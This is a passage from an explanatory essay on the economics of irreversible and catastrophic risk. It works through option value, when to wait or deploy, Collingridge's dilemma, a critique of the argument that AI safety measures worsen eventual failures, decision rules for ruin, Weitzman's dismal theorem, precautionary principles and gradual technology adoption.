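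Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain why this can happen. In their model, people consume a free good that may turn out to be toxic, with harm proportional to the accumulated amount. If science will reveal how toxic it is, people can adjust their later consumption and will be better off on average. Because they expect to be better off, they worry less about the future and consume more now, which is the wealth effect. But they will also respond more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future more variable. A prudent person prepares for a more variable future by consuming less now, which Gollier and colleagues call the precautionary effect.

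Two properties of the utility function v determine which effect is stronger:

absolute risk aversion A = −v″/v′

absolute prudence P = −v‴/v″

When the risk is small, or when the harm has only two possible levels, better information lowers early consumption if and only if P is at least 2A. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ and consumption is c, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so this condition may well fail in practice.

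Their numerical example starts with even odds between two levels of harm and compares getting no information with getting a message that will shift the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. With γ = 0.5, expecting the message lowers the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove the substance faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2, because irreversibility is a further reason for caution. With γ = 2, the two effects work in opposite directions, and better information lowers early consumption in some cases and raises it in others.

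Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that critics have overstated the importance of such results. They show that the irreversibility effect can hold even when the conditions in the literature fail, and they regard two genuine exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. The disagreement arises partly because Gollier and colleagues want conditions that guarantee the effect for every possible improvement in information, while the effect can occur in a particular problem without that guarantee.

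According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. An investor who has already spent all her money can't use a market forecast, so flexibility makes the forecast valuable. But the villagers benefit more from a forecast when they have less flexibility, because it saves their harvest if they have kept only 40 sacks and just saves them grain if they have kept 80.

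### Precaution can be irreversible too

Much spending on precaution is a sunk cost, meaning money that can't be recovered. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of power companies that have to install scrubbers to clean their emissions. If pollution proves less harmful than feared, the companies still can't recover what they spent, which is a reason to wait before requiring scrubbers. Irreversible pollution damage is a reason to require them soon, and Pindyck calls the lasting damage that early adoption avoids a "sunk benefit".

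Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between emitting less today in case the damage is permanent and investing less in pollution control in case the investment turns out to be wasted. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollutant never decays. In that model, faster learning is a reason to emit less at first if precaution involves no sunk costs, but if some of the costs are sunk, it could be a reason to emit either less or more.

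Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example in which a government can spend $2 billion now to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year, or wait ten years to decide. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, the annual damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

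Adopting the policy now has a net present value of $0.5 billion, so the ordinary rule would recommend it. However, if the government waits, it will adopt the policy only if damage is high. The wait saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, in present value, and adds an expected $1.243 billion in damage. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, a narrow margin that is easy to reverse:

| Assumptions | Expected costs saved by waiting ($bn) | Expected damage added by waiting ($bn) | Better choice |
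|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays by 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Both changes | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait |

Slower decay makes the pollution harder to reverse and favours acting now. It also means that each ton does more damage in total, so the comparison isn't purely about irreversibility. Greater uncertainty favours waiting, even though the bad outcome is now $40 instead of $30, because the government would adopt the policy after ten years in the bad case anyway. Waiting lets it avoid paying for a policy it turns out not to need, which is a worse mistake if damage falls to zero than if it falls to $10.

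Sims states in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one, but the second row of the table shows that this can't be a general rule. People who cite irreversibility as a reason for precaution also need to count the irreversible costs of the precaution, including the chance that a temporary measure becomes permanent. In the running example, if waiting required a testing programme with a sunk cost of more than 4, deploying now would be better.

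### When disaster can strike during the wait

In the cases so far, the worst that waiting could do was lose some benefits or let some damage accumulate. Waiting can also lead to an absorbing bad state. For example, a patient who postpones a risky operation may die of the disease.

In the running example, waiting to learn the truth is worth 8 and deploying now is worth 4. Now suppose there is also a background risk h, the probability that some other disaster strikes during the wait and leads to a bad state worth −60, the same as the bad state the technology can cause. Suppose also that deploying a safe technology removes this risk immediately, as a vaccine might end the threat of an epidemic.

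Deploying now is still worth 4. If the technology is safe, the background risk disappears, and if it is dangerous, the loss is 60 already. Waiting is now worth

(1 − h) × 8 − h × 60 = 8 − 68h.

Waiting is better than deploying now only if 8 − 68h > 4, so h must be below 4/68, or about 5.9%. Over a ten-year wait, that limit is a risk of about 0.6% a year.

Suppose instead that nothing terrible can happen during the wait, but the opportunity to deploy may disappear. MichaelA gives the example of a policy proposal that comes too late. If the opportunity disappears with probability w, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − w), which exceeds 4 if w is below 50%. The chooser can accept a much higher chance of missing an opportunity than of suffering a disaster.

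The threshold for h falls quickly if the chooser will learn less than the whole truth. These are the tests from the previous section:

| What the chooser learns by waiting | Value of waiting without background risk | Waiting is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the technology is safe | 8 | 5.9% |
| Result of a test that catches 75% of dangers, with no false alarms | 5 | 1.5% |
| Result of a test that catches 90% of dangers, with 25% false alarms | 4.8 | 1.2% |

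The threshold also depends on the chance that the technology is dangerous. Someone who puts that chance at 30% instead of 20% should wait to find out even if h is as high as 16%, because deploying now is riskier. At 20%, the threshold falls slightly, to about 5.0%, if a dangerous technology leaves people exposed to the same background risk for a second period.

The most important assumption is that deployment would remove the background risk. If even a safe technology did nothing to reduce that risk, deploying now would be worth 4 − 64h, because in a disaster people would lose the 20 they would have gained from a safe technology as well as the 60. Waiting would then be better by 4 − 4h, which is positive unless disaster is certain. If a safe technology removed half of the background risk, waiting would be better for any h below about 11%.

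Anyone who argues for deploying the technology now because the world is dangerous without it therefore has to show that deployment would soon make the world less dangerous, and that people couldn't reduce the danger just as well in some other way while they wait.

### Options that nobody can or will use

An option has value only if someone will later be able and willing to use it. This is a problem for the option value argument for human survival. Some people are unsure whether preventing human extinction is good, because they don't know whether the future will contain more good than bad. The argument is that humanity should still continue for now, because people can choose extinction later if they conclude it would be better, but nobody can reverse it.

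*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that the people in a terrible future would be unlikely to have this choice. To end that future, they would have to reflect carefully, agree on what was best and have the power to do it. If they could do all that, their world would probably not be so terrible. The objection concerns s-risks in particular, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

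Suppose there is a 50% chance of a good future worth 100, a 40% chance of a bad one worth −50, and a 10% chance of a terrible one worth −300. If people could not stop any of these futures, the expected value would be 50 − 20 − 30 = 0. If they could always stop a future that was worse than nothing, the expected value would be 50. If they could stop only the bad one, it would be 50 − 30 = 20.

In this last case, people can stop 80% of the futures that are worse than nothing, weighted by probability. Someone who assumed an 80% chance of stopping in each of those futures would calculate an expected value of 40, twice the correct figure, because they would be treating the ability to stop as independent of how bad things are.

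The post quotes several writers who make similar points. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant parts of space before thinking things through, the distances may prevent them from coordinating later.

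Lukas Gloor agrees that people have exaggerated the argument but thinks it still has some force. Later generations will know more, and even a careful and well-meaning civilisation may have some suffering left to prevent. He thinks option value makes reducing extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. The invented example supports this, since the option in it is worth 20, well above zero.

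A different objection, from a reader of the post, is that later generations may have the power to choose but use it badly. Reflective people might accept great suffering for the sake of other goals, or endorse harsh punishment. This reader thinks the argument works best when the same person keeps the options open and later uses them, though even that person may change for the worse. Another reader objects that the post's title is too broad, because the post is about survival and doesn't show that option value arguments fail in general.

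None of this means that extinction would be better. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, rather than relying on later generations to fix whatever goes wrong. In the example, if people also had a one-in-three chance of stopping the terrible future, the expected value would rise from 20 to 30.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even people who remain free and well-meaning may lose options as they learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

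As an illustration, suppose a technology is harmful, and in each period of use there is a 30% chance that people discover this if they haven't already. They can certainly withdraw it in the first period. In the second, third and fourth periods, the chance of a successful withdrawal falls to 75%, 50% and 25%, and after that it is zero. The chance that they both discover the harm and withdraw the technology is then

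0.3 × 1 + 0.21 × 0.75 + 0.147 × 0.5 + 0.1029 × 0.25 ≈ 56%.

If they kept using it, they would almost certainly discover the harm eventually, but in 44% of cases they would be unable to withdraw it. If the chance of discovery in each period were 60%, they would discover the harm and withdraw it in about 84% of cases. If the chance of discovery stayed at 30% but the chance of withdrawal fell half as fast, they would do so in about 73%. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that are easy to correct.

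If the harms appear only in use, a limited trial can sometimes resolve the dilemma, but waiting before deployment can't. MichaelA suggests piloting a version that is less beneficial but safer or easier to reverse. This helps only if the trial is large enough to reveal the harm and small enough for people to end it.

### When delay makes failure worse

A technology may also become more powerful during the wait, so that a mistake does more harm. In the running example, suppose the chooser waits for the test that catches 75% of dangers. The technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the test misses 25% of dangers, so the chance that a dangerous technology gets through is 5%. If L is the loss when this happens, waiting is worth 8 − 0.05L. At L = 60, waiting is worth 5 and deploying now is worth 4. If L grew to more than 80 during the wait, deploying now would be better.

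In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne draw a much stronger conclusion from a similar idea. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. If she falls now she may break some bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so it is better not to give her the chalk.

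They apply the same reasoning to measures that make AI safer:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. One shouldn't do something if one expects it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't introduce the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but most people will find its conclusion very hard to believe. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

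The certainty in the first premise matters a great deal. Suppose an early failure would cause a loss of 10 and a later, more powerful one a loss of 60. If failure is certain either way, the measure that postpones it increases the loss by 50. But if the measure has a chance s of preventing failure altogether, its expected loss is (1 − s) × 60, which is less than 10 if s is greater than 5/6, or about 83%.

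More generally, let p₀ and L₀ be the chance of failure and the loss without the measure, and p₁ and L₁ the same quantities with it. Leaving aside any other benefits, the measure is worthwhile if

p₁ × L₁ < p₀ × L₀.

In this example the loss becomes six times as large, so the measure has to cut the chance of failure to less than a sixth of what it was. If the chance was 30%, it has to fall below 5%. This is demanding but not impossible, and a measure that raised the loss from 10 to only 12 would have to bring the chance below 25%. Without the premise that failure is certain, the argument is a reason to compare how much the measure raises the loss with how much it lowers the chance of failure, and that comparison may favour safety work.

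Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety measures will ever be good enough. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmers who write the safety code. Second, near-perfect safety is much harder than destruction, which needs no precision. Third, even if the power to protect and the power to harm grow together, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief imbalance does more damage when both are large.

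These points make failure more likely but not certain, since the hazard rate might fall fast enough to keep the total chance of failure small. The fallibility of people and devices is a good reason to expect a lower limit on the hazard rate, but this limit might be very low. At 0.1% a year, the average time to failure would be a thousand years. A measure that kept the rate this low would provide centuries of benefits, and people might use that time to stop the technology from becoming more powerful.

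The second premise also has an exception that matters for absorbing bad states. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, the argument works only up to the point where a failure might cause that much. If the first failure would cause human extinction whenever it came, postponing it would not make it worse in this respect and would give people more time. They reply that the damage from AI may have no maximum, since people could suffer fates worse than death.

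Looking only at the first failure is also misleading. The paper describes a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Somebody can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but doing so is clearly right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI is a less simple case because an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so even an early failure that people learned from would kill at least that many.

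Some measures make a failure less harmful as well as less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a rock face fitted with handles that the climber could grab to slow her fall. She might climb higher because of the handles, but the researchers concede that adding them could still be a great idea because it would reduce the expected injury.

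## How much weight an inescapable loss should get

The absorbing bad state in the running example is worth −60, and ruin in the model of repeated risks is worth 0. The descriptions of the choices don't determine these numbers, so the chooser has to supply them. The best option often depends on them.

### The value of the periods after ruin

Consider again the choice between a safe option that pays 1 per period and a risky one that pays 1.2 but has a 1% hazard rate. With a discount factor of 0.97, the safe option is worth 33.3. The risky one is worth 30.2 if the periods after ruin are worth nothing. Now suppose each of those periods is worth z. The risky option's value V then satisfies

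V = 1.2 + 0.97 × [0.99 × V + 0.01 × z/0.03],

so V = (1.2 + 0.323z)/0.0397.

If ruin means bankruptcy, and a bankrupt person's life is half as good as a cautious person's, then z is 0.5 and the risky option is the better choice, worth 34.3. If ruin means lasting misery and z is −1, the risky option is worth only 22.1. The risky and safe options are equally good when z is about 0.38. A higher-yield option that yields 1.4 with the same hazard beats the safe one when z is 0, but not when z is below about −0.24.

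Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that this is a general problem. Once a permanent failure ends the game, the rules don't determine what the remaining periods are worth. A modeller can assign them zeros, a fixed penalty or some lasting level of utility. Each choice is coherent, but different choices can lead to different rankings of the same strategies. The expected value of a strategy that might fail is therefore ill posed until the modeller specifies payoffs for the periods after failure.

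Kirk's solution is to compare strategies by their chances of survival first, and by their payoffs only if those chances are the same. The chances form a list: the probability of surviving the first period, the first two periods, and so on. The payoffs are averages over the histories in which failure never happens, so nobody has to put a value on failure.

This solution has strange consequences. Kirk compares the lists entry by entry, starting with the first period. A strategy with a 99.9% chance of surviving the first period and no chance of surviving the second therefore ranks above one with a 99.8% chance of surviving forever. If two strategies have the same constant hazard rate, neither has any chance of surviving forever. Kirk gives both a payoff of minus infinity, so they tie even if one yields ten times the reward of the other in every period before failure.

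The paper's main theorem, whose proof is only a sketch, also probably doesn't support putting survival first. It assumes that two strategies are equally good if both give some chance of surviving forever and the histories in which survival happens look the same. A 1% chance of survival would then be as good as a 99% chance, provided the survivors fared equally well.

The narrower claim, that someone has to put a value on failure from outside the game, seems right. But this is also true of the payoffs before failure, which Kirk adds to the rules. People usually have some view about how bad it would be to go bankrupt or to die, even if they can't give an exact figure.

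### Four rules for a small chance of ruin

Suppose a society can deploy a new technology quickly, deploy it slowly or hold back:

| Option | Payoff without ruin | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy quickly | 10 | 1% |
| Deploy slowly | 8 | 0.1% |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

**Expected utility with a finite loss.** If ruin is worth −R, quick deployment has an expected value of 9.9 − 0.01R, slow deployment has 7.992 − 0.001R, and holding back has 0. Quick deployment is best if R is below 212, slow deployment is best if R is between 212 and 7,992, and holding back is best if R is higher. People who agree on every figure in the table could therefore defend any of the three options, depending on the value they give R.

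The main objection is that R is hard to estimate. Some models of AI base R on the value people place on their own lives, but there is no comparable evidence about what they would pay to protect civilisation. A finite R also means that a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. With R = 1,000, the society should accept a 49% chance of ruin for a payoff of 1,000. Defenders of the rule can reply that no gain is that large, or that R should be higher.

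**Infinite or lexical priority for avoiding ruin.** If ruin is infinitely bad, any option that might lead to it has an expected value of minus infinity, so the society should hold back. But suppose holding back also carries a 0.05% chance of ruin, perhaps from an epidemic that the technology could have prevented. Then all three options are worth minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them. A flat ban on accepting any chance of ruin would be worse, since it would forbid all three.

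A lexical rule partly avoids this paralysis by comparing the chances of ruin first, and the payoffs only if those chances are equal. It still favours holding back, because 0.05% is lower than 0.1%. But real options almost never have exactly the same chance of ruin, so the payoffs would hardly ever matter. People would have to give up everything else they valued to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion.

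The **maximin** rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of holding back is 0 and the worst outcome of deploying is ruin, so the society should hold back. The usual objection is that maximin ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin counts as much as a 50% chance.

Maximin also fails if holding back might lead to ruin, because all three options then have the same worst outcome. Comparing their second-worst outcomes, which are 10, 8 and 0, would break the tie in favor of deploying quickly, the most dangerous option.

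**A cap on the probability of ruin** excludes every option whose chance of ruin is above some limit, and the society picks the best of the rest. With a limit of 0.5%, it should deploy slowly, whether or not holding back is safe. Rules of this kind are called "safety-first", though the economist A. D. Roy's original 1952 version minimised the chance of disaster, which is closer to the lexical rule.

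A cap treats risks just above and just below the limit very differently. Slow deployment would be acceptable with a 0.49% chance of ruin but unacceptable with a 0.51% chance, however good its payoff was. The society would also need another rule for cases where every option is above the limit. A cap on each project doesn't limit the total risk either, since ten independent projects that each have a 0.4% chance of ruin have a combined chance of about 3.9%. The limit should therefore apply to everything the society does over a long period, with each project using up part of it.

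The rules give the following advice:

| Rule | If holding back is safe | If holding back has a 0.05% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, R = 100 | Deploy quickly | Deploy quickly |
| Expected utility, R = 1,000 | Deploy slowly | Deploy slowly |
| Expected utility, R = 10,000 | Hold back | Deploy slowly |
| Infinite loss | Hold back | No advice |
| Lexical priority | Hold back | Hold back |
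| Maximin | Hold back | No advice |
| Cap of 0.5% | Deploy slowly | Deploy slowly |

An institution would probably find a cap the easiest of these to apply, because its members can agree on a limit without agreeing on R. But they still need some idea of how bad ruin would be to decide whether the limit should be 0.5% or 0.005%.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The loss can also become infinite without anyone assuming that it is. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) derives this result from ordinary expected utility theory and uncertainty about rare disasters.

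The argument concerns marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, which is higher for people who have less. If relative risk aversion is 2, marginal utility is 1/c², where c is consumption, so halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit. The expected value of marginal utility in the future determines how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption then.

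The other assumption is a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. If the harm from disasters grows faster than their probability falls, expected marginal utility is infinite.

Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If its spread is known, expected marginal utility is finite. But people must estimate the spread from limited observations, and they can't rule out that it is very large. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Expected marginal utility is then infinite, however many observations they have. Because disasters are rare, people would mostly learn about ordinary outcomes from more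 data.

Weitzman roughly guessed that if governments strengthened climate policies only gradually, eventual warming would have a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain and argued that this uncertainty was a reason to take the danger more seriously.

Taken literally, infinite expected marginal utility means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce warming slightly. Weitzman avoids this by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much people value the survival of civilisation. The minimum is about 1% of present consumption if they value survival at 100 times annual consumption per person, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as the value placed on survival does.

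### Replies to the dismal theorem

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) finds unlimited marginal utility implausible. Suppose people could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption. On Weitzman's original utility function, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Since people tolerate tiny chances of extinction when prevention would be ruinously expensive, Nordhaus thinks the loss should count as very large but finite.

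Nordhaus also shows that fat tails alone are not enough to produce an infinite result. In a simplified version of the model, the chance of very low consumption follows a power law with exponent k, and a lower k means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is infinite only if relative risk aversion is at least k + 1. To estimate k, he studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 15%, k was about 4.2. He takes 3 as a representative value. Expected marginal utility would then be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually observe.

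This evidence is not decisive. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimate of k was only 2.4, so a relative risk aversion of about 3.4 would be enough. That estimate is very imprecise and depends partly on one country, Liberia. National disasters are also weak evidence about the chance of a permanent global collapse, because other countries could still trade and send aid.

Nordhaus's most useful point is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not compare policies. If nobody can do anything about the very worst asteroids, they add the same loss to every option and should not affect the decision. So even if the expected loss is infinite, one has to show that a precaution would make the worst outcomes less likely or less harmful before recommending it.

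In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares two distributions of future warming. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of warming above 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. In his deliberately simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of what it would otherwise be, and relative risk aversion is 2.

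Without a limit on marginal utility, its expected value is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to a certain level, Pindyck's formulas give these values:

| Share of consumption left when marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63.1 |
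| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298.2 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

The top row supports Pindyck's conclusion that a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. He therefore thinks economists should focus less on whether the tail is fat or thin and more on the whole range of outcomes and how bad they would be. A significant chance of catastrophe can justify a costly precaution even if the tail is thin.

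The lower rows support Weitzman. Lowering the level at which marginal utility stops rising from 1% to 0.1% of present consumption makes the result almost five times as large with a fat tail, but barely changes it with a thin one. Weitzman had already argued that a limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends on a parameter nobody understands well. Weitzman (2011) was later more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

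So the replies remove the infinity, but it is still hard to decide how bad the worst outcomes would be. For a technology that might cause extinction, that remains true even if everyone agrees on the probability.

### Precautionary principles and the ruin argument

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* offers two precautionary principles for regulators who can't estimate the probabilities or losses precisely. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, how much regulators should pay to keep an option open depends on what the option is worth, as with quasi-option value.

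Sunstein gives several reasons for the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which covers worst cases whether or not they are reversible. People often fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which makes a rule like maximin easier to defend. Neither this principle nor his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle requires regulators to ignore what a precaution costs.

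Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule. If people suspect that an action could cause severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it unless it is nearly certain to be safe. The burden of proof is on whoever proposes the action.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to risks of ruin. One reason is that small risks of ruin add up when people take them repeatedly. They also treat the harm from ruin as potentially infinite, so that no benefit can outweigh even a low probability of it.

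These are separate arguments. The formula for repeated risks already accounts for repetition when the loss is finite, and repetition doesn't show that a single small risk is unacceptable. Assuming an infinite loss would rule out even a single small risk, but it leads to the paralysis described above if refusing to act might also end in ruin.

Suppose a new crop has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible ecological collapse. Without the crop, there is a three-in-a-million chance of a famine that leads to a war from which civilisation never recovers. The strict rule forbids planting the crop, but if applied consistently it also forbids banning it, since a ban would triple the chance of ruin. Sunstein is well known for objecting that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both acting and not acting when there are serious risks on both sides, as there often are.

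In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this result by limiting their principle to harms that are systemic, irreversible and fat-tailed. Most everyday decisions risk only harms that are local, recoverable and thin-tailed, and ordinary risk management is appropriate for those. A factory might injure its workers, for example, but it does not threaten humanity.

This limit prevents paralysis in most cases, but not when both options carry a systemic danger. Taleb and colleagues also distinguish what has evolved from what people have made, and argue that nature's experiments have only local effects. That would be a reason to favour leaving things alone. However, Earth's past mass extinctions were neither local nor man-made, and the world already includes nuclear weapons and other human inventions. Anyone who wants to put the burden of proof on one option needs to show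 that the other is safer.

The strict rule is most convincing when holding back is nearly safe and acting offers a modest benefit. In such cases, maximizing expected utility leads to the same choice if the loss is finite but very large.

### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent every one whose prevention would be worth its cost on its own, even if it has calculated each of those values correctly. In the 2014 version of the paper, they write that judging these events in isolation can lead to policies that are "far from optimal".

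Pindyck's 2010 paper gives an example in which society faces twelve possible catastrophes and would pay 10% of its income to prevent any one of them if it were the only one. It can't pay 120% of its income to prevent all twelve.

He describes two opposing effects. The other catastrophes make the future poorer on average, so preventing any further loss is more valuable. But money spent on preventing them can't be spent on anything else. Unless there are only a few catastrophes, the second effect is stronger, and society should pay less to prevent each one.

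Society may also do best by preventing only some disasters, even when it could afford to prevent them all. In an invented example, five independent disasters each have a 1% chance per year of permanently removing a third of consumption. Preventing each one costs 15% of whatever consumption is left. Relative risk aversion is 2, and people discount future utility by 4% a year.

A disaster multiplies 1/c by 1.5, so each disaster that society doesn't prevent makes the expected value of 1/c grow by 0.5% a year. If n disasters remain, the best policy is the one with the highest value of c × (4 − 0.5n):

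| Disasters prevented | Consumption left, c | 4 − 0.5n | c × (4 − 0.5n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 2.5 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 3.0 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 3.5 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 4.0 | 1.77 |

Preventing any one disaster is worthwhile if society does nothing about the other four, because it raises the score from 1.50 to 1.70. But society should prevent only three of the five. Each disaster it prevents makes the future more secure, so preventing the next one brings a smaller proportional gain for the same proportional cost.

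Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces a chart in which Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven dangers: viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The best set to prevent depends in a complicated way on how risk-averse and patient people are. Two people can therefore agree about a danger's probability and cost but differ on whether it belongs in the set.

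The opposite mistake is possible when every disaster is final. Suppose each of the five would cause extinction, which is worth 0, and utility is proportional to consumption. Preventing one costs 12% of the consumption that is left. With the same 1% hazards and 4% discount rate, the future is worth c/(0.04 + 0.01n), where c is consumption after paying for prevention and n is the number of disasters not prevented.

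If society prevents nothing, this is 1/0.09, or 11.1. Preventing one disaster lowers it to 0.88/0.08, or 11.0, so each precaution fails a cost-benefit test on its own. Preventing all five raises it to 0.53/0.04, or about 13.2. People saved from one cause of extinction may soon die from another, so each precaution is worth more when the others are in place.

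## Economic models of gradual adoption when harm is uncertain

In the running example, the chooser either deploys a technology or holds back. People can often start with a few industries or a few thousand users and expand if nothing goes wrong. How quickly they should expand depends on how they learn about the harm. If evidence arrives with time regardless of use, early use adds risk without helping them learn, but if it arrives only through use, they learn nothing by holding back.

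### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If so, a disaster reveals this at some unknown date, and from then on every sector that uses the technology suffers damage each year.

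Sectors then want to switch back, but each one that was using the new technology has a fixed chance of being locked in permanently. Sectors that had not adopted it lose nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example that language models may be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after it is clear that they harm learning.

The date of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so people learn whether one is coming just by waiting. If they start with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, then 20 years without a disaster reduce the belief to about 8%.

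Suppose a planner cares about everyone's benefits and losses and is indifferent to risk. Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, and H the yearly damage after a disaster, which is at least as large as N. The planner should switch the sector to the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (H − N)/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance of being locked in. The bracket is the present value of a locked-in sector's loss, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus the amount by which damage exceeds new output. ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

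As years pass without harm, μ falls and N's advantage over O grows, so more sectors pass the test. The planner starts with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest, while evidence about the others is still coming in, rather than waiting for certainty and switching every sector at once.

The working-paper version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), has a numerical example. The two technologies start out equally productive, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be locked in. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The formula then gives these shares of sectors using the new technology:

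| Years without a disaster | Belief that a disaster is coming | Share adopting if it grows 2.6% a year | Share adopting if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up. Expected damage is proportional to the probability the planner assigns to harm, so halving that probability roughly doubles the potential damage the planner can tolerate in the next sector, even when the probability is already small.

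Adoption starts very slowly largely because of the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year, so there is nothing to gain by switching then. If it produced 50% more from the beginning and grew by 2.6% a year, then under the same formula about 12% of sectors would adopt it immediately and all of them would within 29 years, instead of 43. The case for gradual adoption still holds with this change, but the figure of several decades is not a forecast for any actual technology.

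### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

The faster-growing technology in the table offers greater potential benefits, and after 20 years slightly more sectors should be using it. But its adoption then falls behind. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons.

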